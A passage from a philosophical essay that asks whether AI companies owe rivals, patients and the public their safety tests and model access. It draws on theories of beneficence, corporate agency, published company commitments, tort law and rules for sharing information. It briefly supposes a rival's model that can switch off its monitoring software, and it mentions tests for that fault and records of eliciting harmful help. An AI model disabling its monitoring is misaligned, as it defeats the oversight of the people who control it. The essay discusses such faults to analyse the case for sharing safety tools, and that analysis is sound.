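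Under the relative measure, the "little cost" condition hardly limits the duty to help. Serving a second country of the same size would cost another $60 million and save another 3,000 lives, so the cost would again be only 2 percent of the gain, even though serving both countries would cost more than the firm earns. The principle therefore becomes nearly as demanding as Singer's stronger one. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh introduced the condition so that people who reject such demanding views could accept their argument, and they lose much of that advantage if they rely on the relative measure. They do think morality can sometimes require substantial sacrifices, but that claim needs a separate defence.

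The absolute measure has a different problem. It favours people with expensive goals. Slater discusses Louis, a character whose main goal in life is to savour very refined food and drink. Miller accepts that Louis may keep far more of his money than other people. Slater also imagines that the billionaire Leona Helmsley, who was famously mean, enjoyed her reputation so much that becoming generous would have made her life worse. Miller's principle would then have let her stay mean. Similarly, if the founder's laboratory needed $99 million a year instead of $95 million, she would owe the patients much less.

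The most plausible view probably uses both measures. The size of the gain affects how strong the reason to help is, and the absolute cost limits what morality can require of any one person. A large company could spend much more than the founder before reaching that limit. If it had a million equal shareholders, a service costing $60 million a year would cost each of them $60 a year, which would be unlikely to cause any of them serious hardship.

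The firm with the safety test is in an easier position. If the fault could kill people, sharing the test would be a small sacrifice by either measure, unless the firm's lead over its rival were all that kept it in business.

### Small costs that add up

Even small sacrifices become a problem if people have to make them repeatedly. *Give Till It Hurts?* describes a dilemma that James Fishkin raised. Any principle strong enough to require someone to make a small sacrifice to save a life becomes overwhelming when she applies it to each of the millions of people in need.

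In *The Strength and Scope of Duty*, Davis (2023) retells Travis Timmerman's example of "Unlucky Lisa", who must get to her bank every day or hackers will steal $200 from her. On the way she always passes children drowning in ponds. Each child's life is worth far more than $200, but if she always stops to save them, she will eventually lose her house, her car and almost everything she enjoys.

Ashford (2003), in *The demandingness of Scanlon’s contractualism*, argues that in the world as it is, a theory based on what each person could reasonably reject isn't much less demanding than one that adds up everybody's welfare. On any given day, a child's objection to drowning is much stronger than Lisa's objection to losing $200.

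Cullity argues that beneficence itself limits what we must give up to help others. Other people's interests can't give me a duty to help them get what it would be wrong for them to have. For example, a man's being cold doesn't oblige me to steal someone else's coat for him. But I can have a duty to help people with their friendships and projects, which makes sense only if it isn't wrong for them to have these things. A morality that required everyone to give them up would therefore undermine one of its own reasons for helping.

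This argument is attractive because it rests on more than a feeling that morality shouldn't be so demanding. But it doesn't establish exactly where the limit lies. Arneson (2004), in *Moral limits on the demands of beneficence?*, is more sceptical and finds no satisfying basis for the limits philosophers have proposed, including fairness, self-respect and a personal right to favour one's own interests.

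For AI developers, the worry about repeated sacrifices applies mainly to providing services, because there will always be another hospital that needs them. Publishing a safety test is a one-time sacrifice, though the firm may lose its lead as a result.

### Does need ever require anyone to help?

Davis, a political scientist, holds that people have no duty to help strangers unless they take one on voluntarily, a view he calls rights minimalism. This doesn't imply that strangers matter little, because Davis distinguishes between a reason's power to justify an action and its power to require one. For example, the pleasure of a summer holiday can justify saving for a year, but it doesn't require anyone to save. He thinks strangers' needs can likewise justify giving away one's home or pension, but can never make it wrong to keep them.

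Davis uses an example from Judith Jarvis Thomson, who imagines that she is dying and that only the touch of the film star Henry Fonda's cool hand can save her. It would be very nice of him to fly across the United States to do it, but she has no right to make him. Thomson thinks she has no right even if he only has to cross the room, because it would be odd for a right to disappear as it became harder to respect. Fonda would be indecent to refuse, but Davis concludes that he would still break no moral requirement.

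Most people would find this very hard to accept, but Davis thinks their intuitions about aid are nearly worthless as evidence, because people who don't want to give have a selfish reason to deny a duty to help, and people who affirm one can win approval without giving anything. He would rather choose a theory for its other merits. If strangers have a claim to help, he expects the duty to be demanding, like Singer's, rather than the moderate one most philosophers favour.

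Davis thinks the main merit of minimalism is that it doesn't make one person's rights depend on other people's interests. Suppose an evil billionaire offers to end world poverty if you let him murder you. Even some philosophers with moderate views think you would have to accept. Davis thinks a theory that could require this fails to take people seriously as separate individuals.

Davis is right that needing something doesn't entitle people to another person's life. But a theory could reject such extreme demands and still require Fonda to cross the room. The billionaire example also seems to rely heavily on the kind of intuition that Davis distrusts. His conclusion depends partly on how he uses words, since he favours the view that an act breaks a moral requirement only if others could in principle step in to prevent it. Someone who uses "wrong" more broadly might say that Fonda's indecency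 is what makes his refusal wrong.

Davis's view would in any case give a developer only limited protection. It concerns only people's rights over their own bodies and takes no position on property or on whether governments should redistribute resources. It would protect the engineers' time, but would not by itself protect the firm's files, chips or profits.

### Autonomy as a permission not to help

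*Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy* (Pummer 2025) offers a more moderate defence of refusing to help. Pummer thinks there are strong reasons to help strangers almost everywhere. If you could save someone drowning thousands of miles away by pressing a button that put a life buoy within their reach, you would have to press it, even if this required a significant sacrifice. Such reasons make helping obligatory unless something permits you to refuse. You may refuse if the sacrifice would be very great, such as losing both your arms. Pummer argues that autonomy can also permit refusal.

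To separate autonomy from sacrifice, Pummer considers cases in which helping would leave the helper better off. Suppose you could spend your working life in medicine or music. You would enjoy both equally, but medicine would pay much more and let you save many lives. Pummer thinks it would still be permissible to choose music. He says the same about a musician who could become rich by spending two years setting up a company that delivers medicine in developing countries, but would rather carry on as a musician.

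On his account, you have this permission because the options contain different valuable things, and it is up to you which of them your life will contain. The permission is stronger the more the options differ and the more you care about the differences. If the options hardly differ, it almost vanishes. For example, two careers might be identical except that you wear red-tinted glasses in one and green-tinted in the other, and you might not mind which. If the green-tinted career would save lives, you must take it, even though decades of your life are at stake.

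The permission also mainly protects people's choices about their own lives. In another of Pummer's cases, you can save a life by donating $1, but doing so would make you miss an interview for a career in music. He thinks you may go to the interview. But if you are driving a bus and a passenger would miss the interview, your mild preference that the passenger become a musician doesn't entitle you to let someone die.

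In an AI company, this permission would probably protect a mathematician who didn't want to spend ten years on medical imaging. It would also let a founder decide not to start a medical company, even a profitable one. It would give much less protection to a firm that refused to share a finished safety test, because sending a file hardly changes the course of anyone's life. An objection about lost sales would be a separate argument about cost. A manager who refuses on behalf of shareholders she has never met may also be more like the bus driver than the musician.

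Pummer finds it plausible that people have no such permission when others have a right to their help. If the argument from human rights is sound, the firm therefore can't answer the patients by appealing to its employees' autonomy. Where the permission applies, the reasons to help are just as strong, and the mathematician would do something good if she changed her mind. Autonomy limits positive duties here, whereas Kant and Gewirth tried to derive them from it.

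### Is there a hidden premise about community?

Someone who thinks all positive duties depend on community might suspect that these arguments rest on an unstated assumption of community. Singer appeals to "impartiality, universalizability, equality, or whatever" to argue that distance makes no moral difference. The Universal Declaration says people should treat each other "in a spirit of brotherhood". *Contractualism and Poverty Relief* says that looking for principles everyone can accept is a way of standing in "mutual recognition" with others.

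Sinclair comes closest to making such a premise explicit. He thinks that leaving a child to drown in a shallow pond is wrong because it shows a failure of basic recognition or solidarity. This failure is clearest when someone grasps a particular person's plight and refuses to help. In his example, George dials a wrong number and reaches Roman, a stranger in another state, who collapses during the call. George must call an ambulance. But a cyclist who doesn't notice a child slipping through a broken school gate towards a river doesn't commit the same wrong, even if he has warned the authorities for years that this would happen.

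If Sinclair is right, a firm that knows about the fault in its rival's model is in George's position. A firm that knows only that many people in poor countries die of undetected illnesses may be more like the cyclist, at least until a hospital sends it some patients' scans. Ignorance doesn't excuse a firm that avoids reading its mail. Sinclair accepts that failing to pay attention can be wrong, as when a father never checks on a small child in the bath, but he doubts that people generally have to look out for strangers as parents do for their children.

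George and Roman are connected only by a wrong number. They have no shared history or purpose, so they are hardly a community. George only has to recognise that Roman's life matters as much as anyone's. This claim about equal moral standing is much weaker than a claim about membership. Members of a community can ask things of each other that they can't ask of outsiders, and they have to point to something that makes them members. Everyone has equal moral standing without needing such a tie. Cullity similarly says that our reasons to promote other people's welfare don't depend on being their partners in a joint activity.

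Libertarians also have to assume that people have equal standing, because otherwise they couldn't explain why it is wrong to kill or rob a stranger. If that assumption counted as a premise about community, negative duties would depend on community too.

For the same reason, equal standing isn't enough to establish a duty to help. Davis believes every person has incomparable value but denies the duty, and Miller believes in equal respect but limits it. The arguments from beneficence and human rights require a further premise, that a person's need can make it wrong for others not to help. A hermit could accept this premise, since it is about need.

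The argument from birthplace may also require some tie between the people involved, such as a common government. Suppose explorers found people on another planet who lived half as long as we do, and we could easily cure them. We would have a strong reason to do it, but it is less clear that their short lives would have been *unfair* before anyone on Earth had heard of them. People who think unfairness is simply undeserved bad luck would say they were unfair. Those who think, like Nagel, that economic justice applies only among people under shared institutions would probably disagree, and for them the argument from birthplace would depend on such a tie.

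## Companies as holders of the duty: agency, promises, law and fair shares

Even if people's need can create a duty to help them, it is harder to say who has that duty when the AI developer is a company, as it usually is, than when it is one person. No single person in a company can give away a model that reads medical scans. If there is a duty to share the model, it could belong to the company itself, the people who run it, or a government that should already have paid for the scans.

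### Is a company an agent?

Like an agent, a company has purposes, makes plans and changes them when they fail. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group's view can differ from the views of most of its members, in reply to the objection that only a company's staff really act.

Suppose three directors agree that their firm should share its safety test if and only if the fault it detects is dangerous and publishing the test is harmless. The first director believes both things, the second believes only that the fault is dangerous, and the third believes only that publishing is harmless. Two of the three accept each condition, so if the board votes on the conditions separately and follows its own rule, the firm will share the test even though only the first director thinks it should. That decision is hard to attribute to anyone except the firm.

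A company probably has agency, though its founders, its owners and the law determine most of its purposes. It also has free choice in a legal sense, since it can own chips, sign contracts and turn customers away. But free choice matters to a person because she has a life to lead. A company has no such life, so its freedom matters because of how it benefits owners, staff and customers. When a firm says "we built it, and we choose who uses it", we can therefore ask whose freedom is at stake. For example, a shareholder who has never heard of a firm's safety test loses very little freedom if the firm shares it.

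Self-legislation is the least likely of the three. A company can adopt principles and discipline staff who break them, but Kant had in mind a will that understands for itself why a principle is binding. The people in the boardroom seem to do that understanding, rather than the company itself. Companies are still open to criticism. List and Pettit think a group is responsible for what it does if it can understand the reasons for and against its options and act on them.

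### If only the members are autonomous

If companies lack autonomy in the sense that matters, the arguments of Kant and Gewirth apply to the people inside them. Their duty differs from a sole owner's. An engineer who thinks the patients ought to get help can't send the weights to a hospital, because they aren't hers to give. She can raise the matter with her managers, and a director can put it to a vote.

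Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use the word "technologists" for everyone with real authority over a technology's design, funding, management or use, including investors and policymakers. This definition is sensibly based on power instead of job titles. But each of these people can say that somebody else is responsible. The engineer says managers decide, the managers say the board decides, and the board says it answers to shareholders. All of them might do their small part and the test might still not be shared. This is a good practical reason to say that the company has a duty too. The company's duty also remains when the directors who first recognised it leave.

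Directors' responsibility for other people's money is a weaker excuse for not sharing at the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, because both are public benefit corporations. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the company, unlike a conventional corporation, must advance its stated mission and consider everyone its business affects. But this legal form mainly permits directors to care about outsiders. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe outsiders no duty merely because of their interest in the mission, so a hospital couldn't sue for access.

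### Promising

Autonomy includes the authority to give up some of one's freedom. If I promise to drive you to hospital on Friday, you have a claim to that ride, and only you can release me from the promise. Promising is therefore the least disputed way to derive a positive duty from autonomy. Nozick accepts it, and so does Engelhardt, who thinks strangers owe each other little beyond what they have promised. A promise also specifies what the promiser must do and for whom.

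To promise, I have to take on an obligation to somebody that is definite enough for both of us to tell whether I have met it. Many encouraging statements aren't promises. "I hope to come on Friday" expresses an aim, "I expect I'll come" is a forecast, and "people should visit their friends in hospital" is a recommendation.

Companies make promises when they sign contracts, but it is harder to say whether their public commitments are also promises. A promise to humanity has no obvious recipient who could enforce it or release the company from it. And a company that reserves the right to change its policy has promised only to follow the policy until it changes, and perhaps to give warning. Even so, someone who relied on the policy, such as a researcher who took a job because of it, may have a fair complaint if the company quietly drops it.

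### What OpenAI has undertaken

OpenAI's early mission expressed an aspiration, not a promise. Fortune (2026) traced the mission through the company's filings and found that in 2016 and 2017 OpenAI wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" and wanted to share openly with a larger community.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI commits to using any influence it gains over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, "for the benefit of all". This is a promise to humanity, but it is so vague that almost any business plan could satisfy it. The charter also makes a much more definite promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI gives a typical trigger, a better-than-even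 chance of success within two years, but it leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and presumably decides for itself which projects are safety-conscious.

That is a promise to help a competitor, which is rare in any industry. OpenAI seems to have abandoned it. Altman (2026), who runs OpenAI, left the clause out of the five principles he set out for the company in *Our principles*, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. But the charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, so it is unclear whether the company considers itself bound. If no project ever met the condition, OpenAI hasn't failed to help anyone it promised to help. But people who joined or funded the company partly because of the clause deserve an explanation, and Altman himself writes that OpenAI will be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating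 principles change".

In place of the clause, Altman offers a forecast that there will be periods when OpenAI needs to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further.

*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) lists three main goals for OpenAI, one of which is to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI", but gives no date or price. It also says everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity AI creates, which falls short of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's Central Claim.

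OpenAI predicted in its charter that it would publish less of its work over time but that sharing safety research would become more important. It has more recently recommended that leading labs agree to share safety research and what they learn about new risks. A company that recommends such an agreement has not yet entered into one, but it would find it awkward to refuse if other labs proposed it.

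### What Anthropic has undertaken

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains some definite promises to publish. Anthropic will release a redacted report on its models' risks every three to six months. If its models become able to replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic will also work out how governments could detect and respond to the most worrying threats, and share this with policymakers.

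Other promises depend on competitors' models and safeguards. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it. But the policy contains no promise to help a competitor match Anthropic's safeguards, so a firm in Anthropic's position could keep every promise in it and still withhold the safety test from its rival.

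The policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace.

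That is a serious argument against promising to pause regardless of what others do. It doesn't apply to promising to share a safety test, because a rival that receives the test can fix its model even if no other company shares anything.

Anthropic says openly that the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and it keeps a dated list of changes to them. In October 2026, for example, it retired a goal about checking that its models follow their constitution, the document that describes how they should behave. This did not break a promise, because Anthropic had not presented the goal as a hard commitment.

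Anthropic's most specific commitment to share benefits is probably its $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation. Anthropic says it will provide grants, free use of its models and technical support over four years for work on health, education and economic mobility. But the patients and farmers who would benefit aren't parties to the arrangement, so if Anthropic failed to deliver, it would break its promise to the foundation, not to them.

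### Joint undertakings

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all members have signed an agreement to make it easier to share information about threats, weaknesses and advances in capability. *FMF Information Sharing* dates the signing to March 2025 and lists ways of getting round a model's safeguards among the things members may share. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared such information, including collections of these methods and improved safety protocols.

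The Forum's agreement comes closer than anything else to a promise between rivals. But the Forum describes the sharing as voluntary, so the agreement seems to provide a secure channel without obliging members to share any particular finding. It would cover a flaw that lets a model switch off its monitoring software. If both firms in the example were members, the one with the test couldn't claim that it had no safe way to share it, though it could still say that it had never promised to do so.

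Promises made to governments are often narrower than they sound. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, leading developers agreed to publish anonymous, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, as Fortune (2026) reported. That is a fairly definite promise to share information, but not tools or models. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter on AI-enabled cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes it as a call for "collective action", so it is an appeal to everyone, including the signatories.

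### The Windfall Clause and what came after it

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a much more exact promise, the Windfall Clause. An AI company would commit in advance to give away part of its profits if they became enormous compared with the world economy. To take invented figures, suppose a company promised 20 percent of any profit above 1 percent of world output, and world output were $100 trillion. A company that made $900 billion would owe nothing, and one that made $1.5 trillion would owe $100 billion. A company could sign such a clause at little expected cost while a windfall was still unlikely. If one came, the company would have a clear duty to share money but could keep its technology.

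No leading developer appears to have adopted the clause. OpenAI had a rule with a similar purpose, which capped investors' returns and sent everything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that the company removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, instead received 26 percent of the company, then worth about $130 billion, and will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The Foundation gains from moderate success as well as from a windfall. But if the company became extremely valuable, other investors would keep gains that the cap would have sent to the nonprofit.

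Whether this broke a promise depends on who could agree to the change. The open letter Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's articles of incorporation commit it to benefiting all of humanity instead of "the private gain of any person". Charity law partly solves the problem of promises to humanity, because state attorneys general can enforce a charity's purpose on the public's behalf. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated with OpenAI for nearly a year. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* lists safety commitments among the results, including a veto for the nonprofit over new model releases. OpenAI made these commitments to officials who can go to court, but they concern safety and control and give nobody a right to use a model.

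In a statement from OpenAI, the Foundation also announced an initial $25 billion commitment, part of it for health research. The amount is specified, but no particular patient or laboratory is entitled to any of it.

### Reasonable care and rescue

Companies also have legal duties they never promised to accept. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that American law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A developer owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who are not its customers. If it released a model without checking for misuse or adding reasonable safeguards, and a criminal used the model to write a destructive computer worm, the victims might be able to sue. Courts have hardly begun to decide such cases, and some may hold that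 the criminal's act relieves the developer of liability.

The legal duty of care is mostly a negative duty not to endanger people. It doesn't require a firm to share its safety test with a rival, but sharing the test can affect what counts as reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo at risk. Similarly, once a cheap and effective safety test is public, a developer that doesn't run it will find it hard to claim that it took reasonable care. If the test stays secret, the rival can say that it had no way of knowing about the fault the test would have revealed, which may weaken the legal position of the people the fault injures.

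The law requires much less of bystanders. In the United States, a stranger generally has no legal duty to rescue anyone, so a strong swimmer with no connection to a drowning child may legally watch the child drown. A few states, including Vermont and Minnesota, require reasonable help in an emergency, and France and Germany make it a crime to refuse. These laws cover emergencies like the one involving Stohr's unconscious driver, and it would be a stretch to apply them to a company whose product could help patients on another continent.

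The law makes exceptions for people with a special relationship. Lior's *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026) discusses a California case in which a patient told his therapists that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and later did. The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people their patients seriously threaten. Twenty-nine states now impose a duty to warn or protect, and another 17 permit therapists to warn.

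Lior would extend a narrow version of this duty to AI companies. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended the account of a user in British Columbia over disturbing conversations but decided not to tell the police, because it saw no evidence of an immediate risk. The following February the user killed eight people and herself. Lior's proposal might require a company to act once its systems had flagged a dangerous user and its staff had reviewed the case.

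This duty depends on the company's relationship with its own user. The firm with the safety test has no such relationship with its rival, unless the rival hired it to check the model. Lior's main worry about making the duty too broad is that companies will have a reason not to look for problems if knowing about them creates liability. A law that made firms share every fault they found in competitors' products might similarly discourage them from testing those products. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance, but such ignorance would be harder to prove against a firm that was never obliged to test its rival's model.

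### Respecting human rights

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give states a duty to protect human rights and companies a responsibility to respect them. Companies are expected to avoid harming people's rights and to deal with any harm they are involved in. This includes trying to prevent abuses directly linked to their products through business partners, even if the companies did not contribute to those abuses.

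The Principles don't create new legal obligations, and they don't make companies responsible for fulfilling everyone's right to health. A company may choose to support rights in other ways, but donations can't make up for violating them. By this standard, the firm with the scan-reading model must make sure it doesn't mistreat the patients it serves, but it may decline to serve others. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from human rights therefore requires considerably more of companies than the Principles, the main international standard for business.

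### Laws on disclosure

Even the new laws written specifically for AI developers do not seem to require them to share capabilities or safety tools. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. It also includes plans for a public computing cluster for researchers, which the state would provide rather than the developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

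The European Union's AI Act goes somewhat further. Kierans and colleagues explain that it presumes a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> basic calculations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and give technical information to businesses that build on their models. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model to evaluate it, but a hospital that wants to use the model can't demand access.

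None of these laws makes a developer give a competitor a safety tool or let the public use a model. They require disclosure, which can help others indirectly, because a published framework may describe a safeguard that a rival can copy. They also make some voluntary statements harder to abandon, since a developer in California can be fined for ignoring the safety framework it has published. Developers mostly ask for more law of the same kind. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) wants governments to require testing, outside evaluators and disclosure, and it treats investment in society's defences against biological and cyber attacks as a job for governments and other sectors.

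### States first, or everyone at once?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe two ways to assign the duties that come with human rights. Institutionalists think states hold these duties first. If a state can't or won't help its people, the duty passes outwards to others, such as richer countries or whoever has the means, in what Jeremy Waldron calls "waves of duty". Interactionists think everyone, including companies, has these duties directly and from the start, though each has some choice about how to fulfil them.

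On the institutionalist view, the firm could tell the hospitals to ask their health ministry first. That is reasonable if the ministry has money but is misspending it, and only as long as the patients can wait. If they will die while the ministry argues, the firm, or at least someone outside the country, already has a duty to help. On the interactionist view, the firm has a duty from the beginning, but its freedom to choose among causes makes that duty less strict. In practice the two views often lead to the same conclusion. They differ most when a state is capable but unwilling, because an institutionalist will put more effort into making the state do its job.

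The order hardly matters for the safety test, because no government has the test and so nobody comes before the firm. A government could require disclosure, but it would first have to know that the test existed.

### Fair shares and other people's slack

When several parties can help, each seems to owe only part of the total. Suppose three companies have equally good models for reading scans, and serving the hospitals would cost $50 million a year. Their yearly revenues are $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion. Equal shares would be about $17 million each. Shares in proportion to revenue would be $30 million, $15 million and $5 million, which seems fairer because the same sum is a much heavier burden for the smallest company.

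The largest company might refuse to pay. The philosopher Liam Murphy thinks that people who have done their fair share needn't do more because others haven't done theirs. On his view, the two remaining companies would pay $20 million between them, and most of the patients would go without. Other philosophers, including Anja Karnein and Zofia Stemplowska, whom Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite, argue that people can have a duty to make up for what others fail to do. If the two companies covered the gap in proportion to revenue, they would pay $37.5 million and $12.5 million.

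Murphy is right that this is unfair to the companies that step in. But their complaint is against the company that refused, and the patients had no part in that. If two children are drowning and the other passer-by walks away after I have saved one, I can't leave the second child in the water because she was his to save. Bauhn's rule about parents and lifeguards leads to the same result. The companies that step in could reasonably demand repayment later, or ask for a law that makes everyone contribute. The usual limits on cost still apply, so the smallest company may eventually be entitled to stop.

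The idea of fair shares is less useful for the safety test, because nobody can hand over a third of a test. If only one firm has the test, that firm's fair share is to hand over all of it.

### Is being able to help enough?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that when states fail, claims based on human rights attach to the "custodians" of a technology because they are the most able to help. In their argument, the patients' need creates the claim, and capacity only helps to decide who must meet it. Capacity can't create a responsibility by itself. A concert pianist may be better able than anyone to cheer up her bored neighbour, but she doesn't owe him a recital. He would first need a claim to somebody's help.

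Capacity alone often does not settle who holds the duty. The firm may be best able to read the scans, but a rich government is probably better able to pay for them, and the health ministry is better able to treat the people whose scans show a tumour. Capacity singles out one party only when nobody else can provide what is missing, as with the test.

John Ruggie, the political scientist who drafted the UN Guiding Principles, thought it troubling to base companies' responsibilities on capacity. He warned in 2010 that a large company in a small, poor country could soon be taking over more and more of the government's work. The company would be unelected, and the state would have less reason to build its own services. This is a strong objection to making the firm run a country's radiology service indefinitely, but it has almost no force against asking a firm to send a file to its rival, because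 no government would have done that anyway.

How a company came to be the only one able to help also matters. If the firm had bought a start-up that was already reading the hospitals' scans and then closed the service, the case for a duty would no longer rest only on the firm's capacity to help. It would have made the patients worse off, and it could hardly object that they had no particular reason to turn to it.

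## What the duty would require for safety tools and for access to models

A developer that accepts a duty to help still has to decide what to share, with whom and in what form. This is usually simpler for a safety test than for a powerful model, because the developer may have good reasons to give some people less access to the model than they ask for.

### Why safety tools are the easier case

One developer's mistake can hurt people who have never used its products. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that researchers want international rules partly because harm from AI can cross borders and partly because competing states may neglect safety. A firm that makes only its own models safer therefore leaves people exposed to the dangers of other developers' models.

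Some invented figures show how much sharing a safety test can reduce risk. Suppose five firms each have a 2 percent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, independently of each other. The chance of at least one accident is 9.6 percent. One firm then writes a test that halves the risk for any firm that uses it. If it keeps the test to itself, the chance of at least one accident falls to 8.7 percent. If all five firms use the test, it falls to 4.9 percent. About four-fifths of the possible reduction therefore depends on sharing the existing test with the other four firms.

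A firm that shares its safety tools may benefit too, since a disaster at a rival could frighten the firm's own customers and lead to stricter rules for everyone. That benefit might help persuade shareholders, but the firm's duty to people the rival's model could injure doesn't depend on it.

A test may also leave the rival more confident than it should be when it releases its model. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes in how testers word a question can change the results a lot. They also quote the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, as saying that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. So along with the test, the firm owes its rival an honest account of what the test misses.

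Publishing the test isn't always the best way to share it. If the questions are public, a developer can train its model on them, perhaps by accident, and the model may then pass without being any safer. Where that is a risk, the firm would do better to keep the questions private and run the test on other companies' models.

### Tests that help attackers or rivals

The case for sharing weakens when a tool is useful for something other than safety. To test whether a model could help with a cyberattack, for example, testers have to try hard to get that help out of it, and a detailed record of how they succeeded would be useful to a criminal. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, discusses this problem for the British and American government institutes that test AI models and have to decide what to tell their counterparts in other countries. She asks whether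 a piece of information would expose a company's secrets, and whether it would advance AI capabilities or help someone do harm if it leaked.

By default, she would share testing standards, definitions of an AI incident and the software that runs the tests, because they do neither. She would decide case by case whether to share detailed testing methods, early research results and forecasts of what future models will be able to do. She would normally withhold model weights, test results from unreleased models and reports of break-ins at AI companies, though she allows that a government might share some of these with a trusted ally.

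Thurnherr asks what serves the British and American governments, not what anyone owes. Her classification is still useful here because a duty of beneficence depends on how much the helper gives up and how much good the help does. It also shows that "safety tool" is too broad a category for one rule, since a firm could owe everyone its definition of an incident but almost nobody its notes on how to get a model to misbehave.

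She also worries that if every institute adopts the same methods, they will all miss the same faults, so some duplication is healthy. This is a good reason for a rival to keep working on its own tests, but a weak reason to withhold a good test from it.

The hardest objection is that safety work can speed up a careless competitor. Thurnherr notes that research that makes a system safer also makes it more reliable, and a more reliable product is easier to sell. The objection is weak in the example of the two firms because the rival is about to release its model anyway. But if the rival had delayed the release because it knew about the fault, the test might be all it needed to start selling a model with other faults nobody had looked for. Before sharing the test, the firm could reasonably ask the rival to agree to wider testing. Staying silent would be harder to justify, since the rival might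 release the model with a fix that didn't work.

### Rivals that have shared anyway

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried one way of sharing the benefit of safety tests without handing over the tests themselves. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that in the summer of 2025 each company ran safety evaluations on the other's publicly available models, partly to find problems that the other's own tests had missed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated attempts at misuse.

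Companies rarely announce that a competitor's product did better than their own, which makes the results more believable. But the companies tested models that were already on sale. Faults that matter on the day of release have to be found before then, which requires a company to let a competitor examine an unreleased model or to run the competitor's test itself.

The British institute has taken a different approach with Inspect, its software for building and running evaluations, which anyone can download. Thurnherr considers it safe to share and thinks it could help institutes in other countries contribute sooner. Inspect is mainly a tool for running tests rather than a list of dangerous questions, so it is easy to share but wouldn't by itself reveal the fault in the rival's model.

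Sharing between rival states is harder, but it has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks, so that nobody could set one off without authorisation. American officials deliberately let the Soviet Union learn of the idea, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been catastrophic for Americans too. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines why the United States has given rivals this kind of help in some cases and held back in others. He attributes much of the difference to the complexity of the technology. Officials can explain the basic idea of a lock in a speech, but more intricate safeguards require engineers from both sides to work together, which takes trust and risks exposing how the weapons work.

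A test of whether a model will switch off its monitoring software is probably closer to the simple lock if it only involves giving the model tasks and watching what it does. If engineers have to look inside the model, each side has more to hide. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting with shared protocols and with methods for checking that the other side is keeping an agreement. Both are useful only if the other side has them, so a country gains little by keeping them secret.

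### When access really helps someone

People can be given a model and get nothing from it. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, offer a way to judge whether a technology has helped somebody. They build on the work of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who assess people's lives by what they can do and be, and treat possessions as a means to that. The basic formula is:

*b = f(x; s, c)*

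Here *x* is what a person has, *s* is the society she lives in, *c* is her personal traits, such as her eyesight or ability to read, and *f* is how she uses what she has. The result, *b*, is what she manages to do and be. A library book adds to what a villager can do only if she can read it and there is a road to the library.

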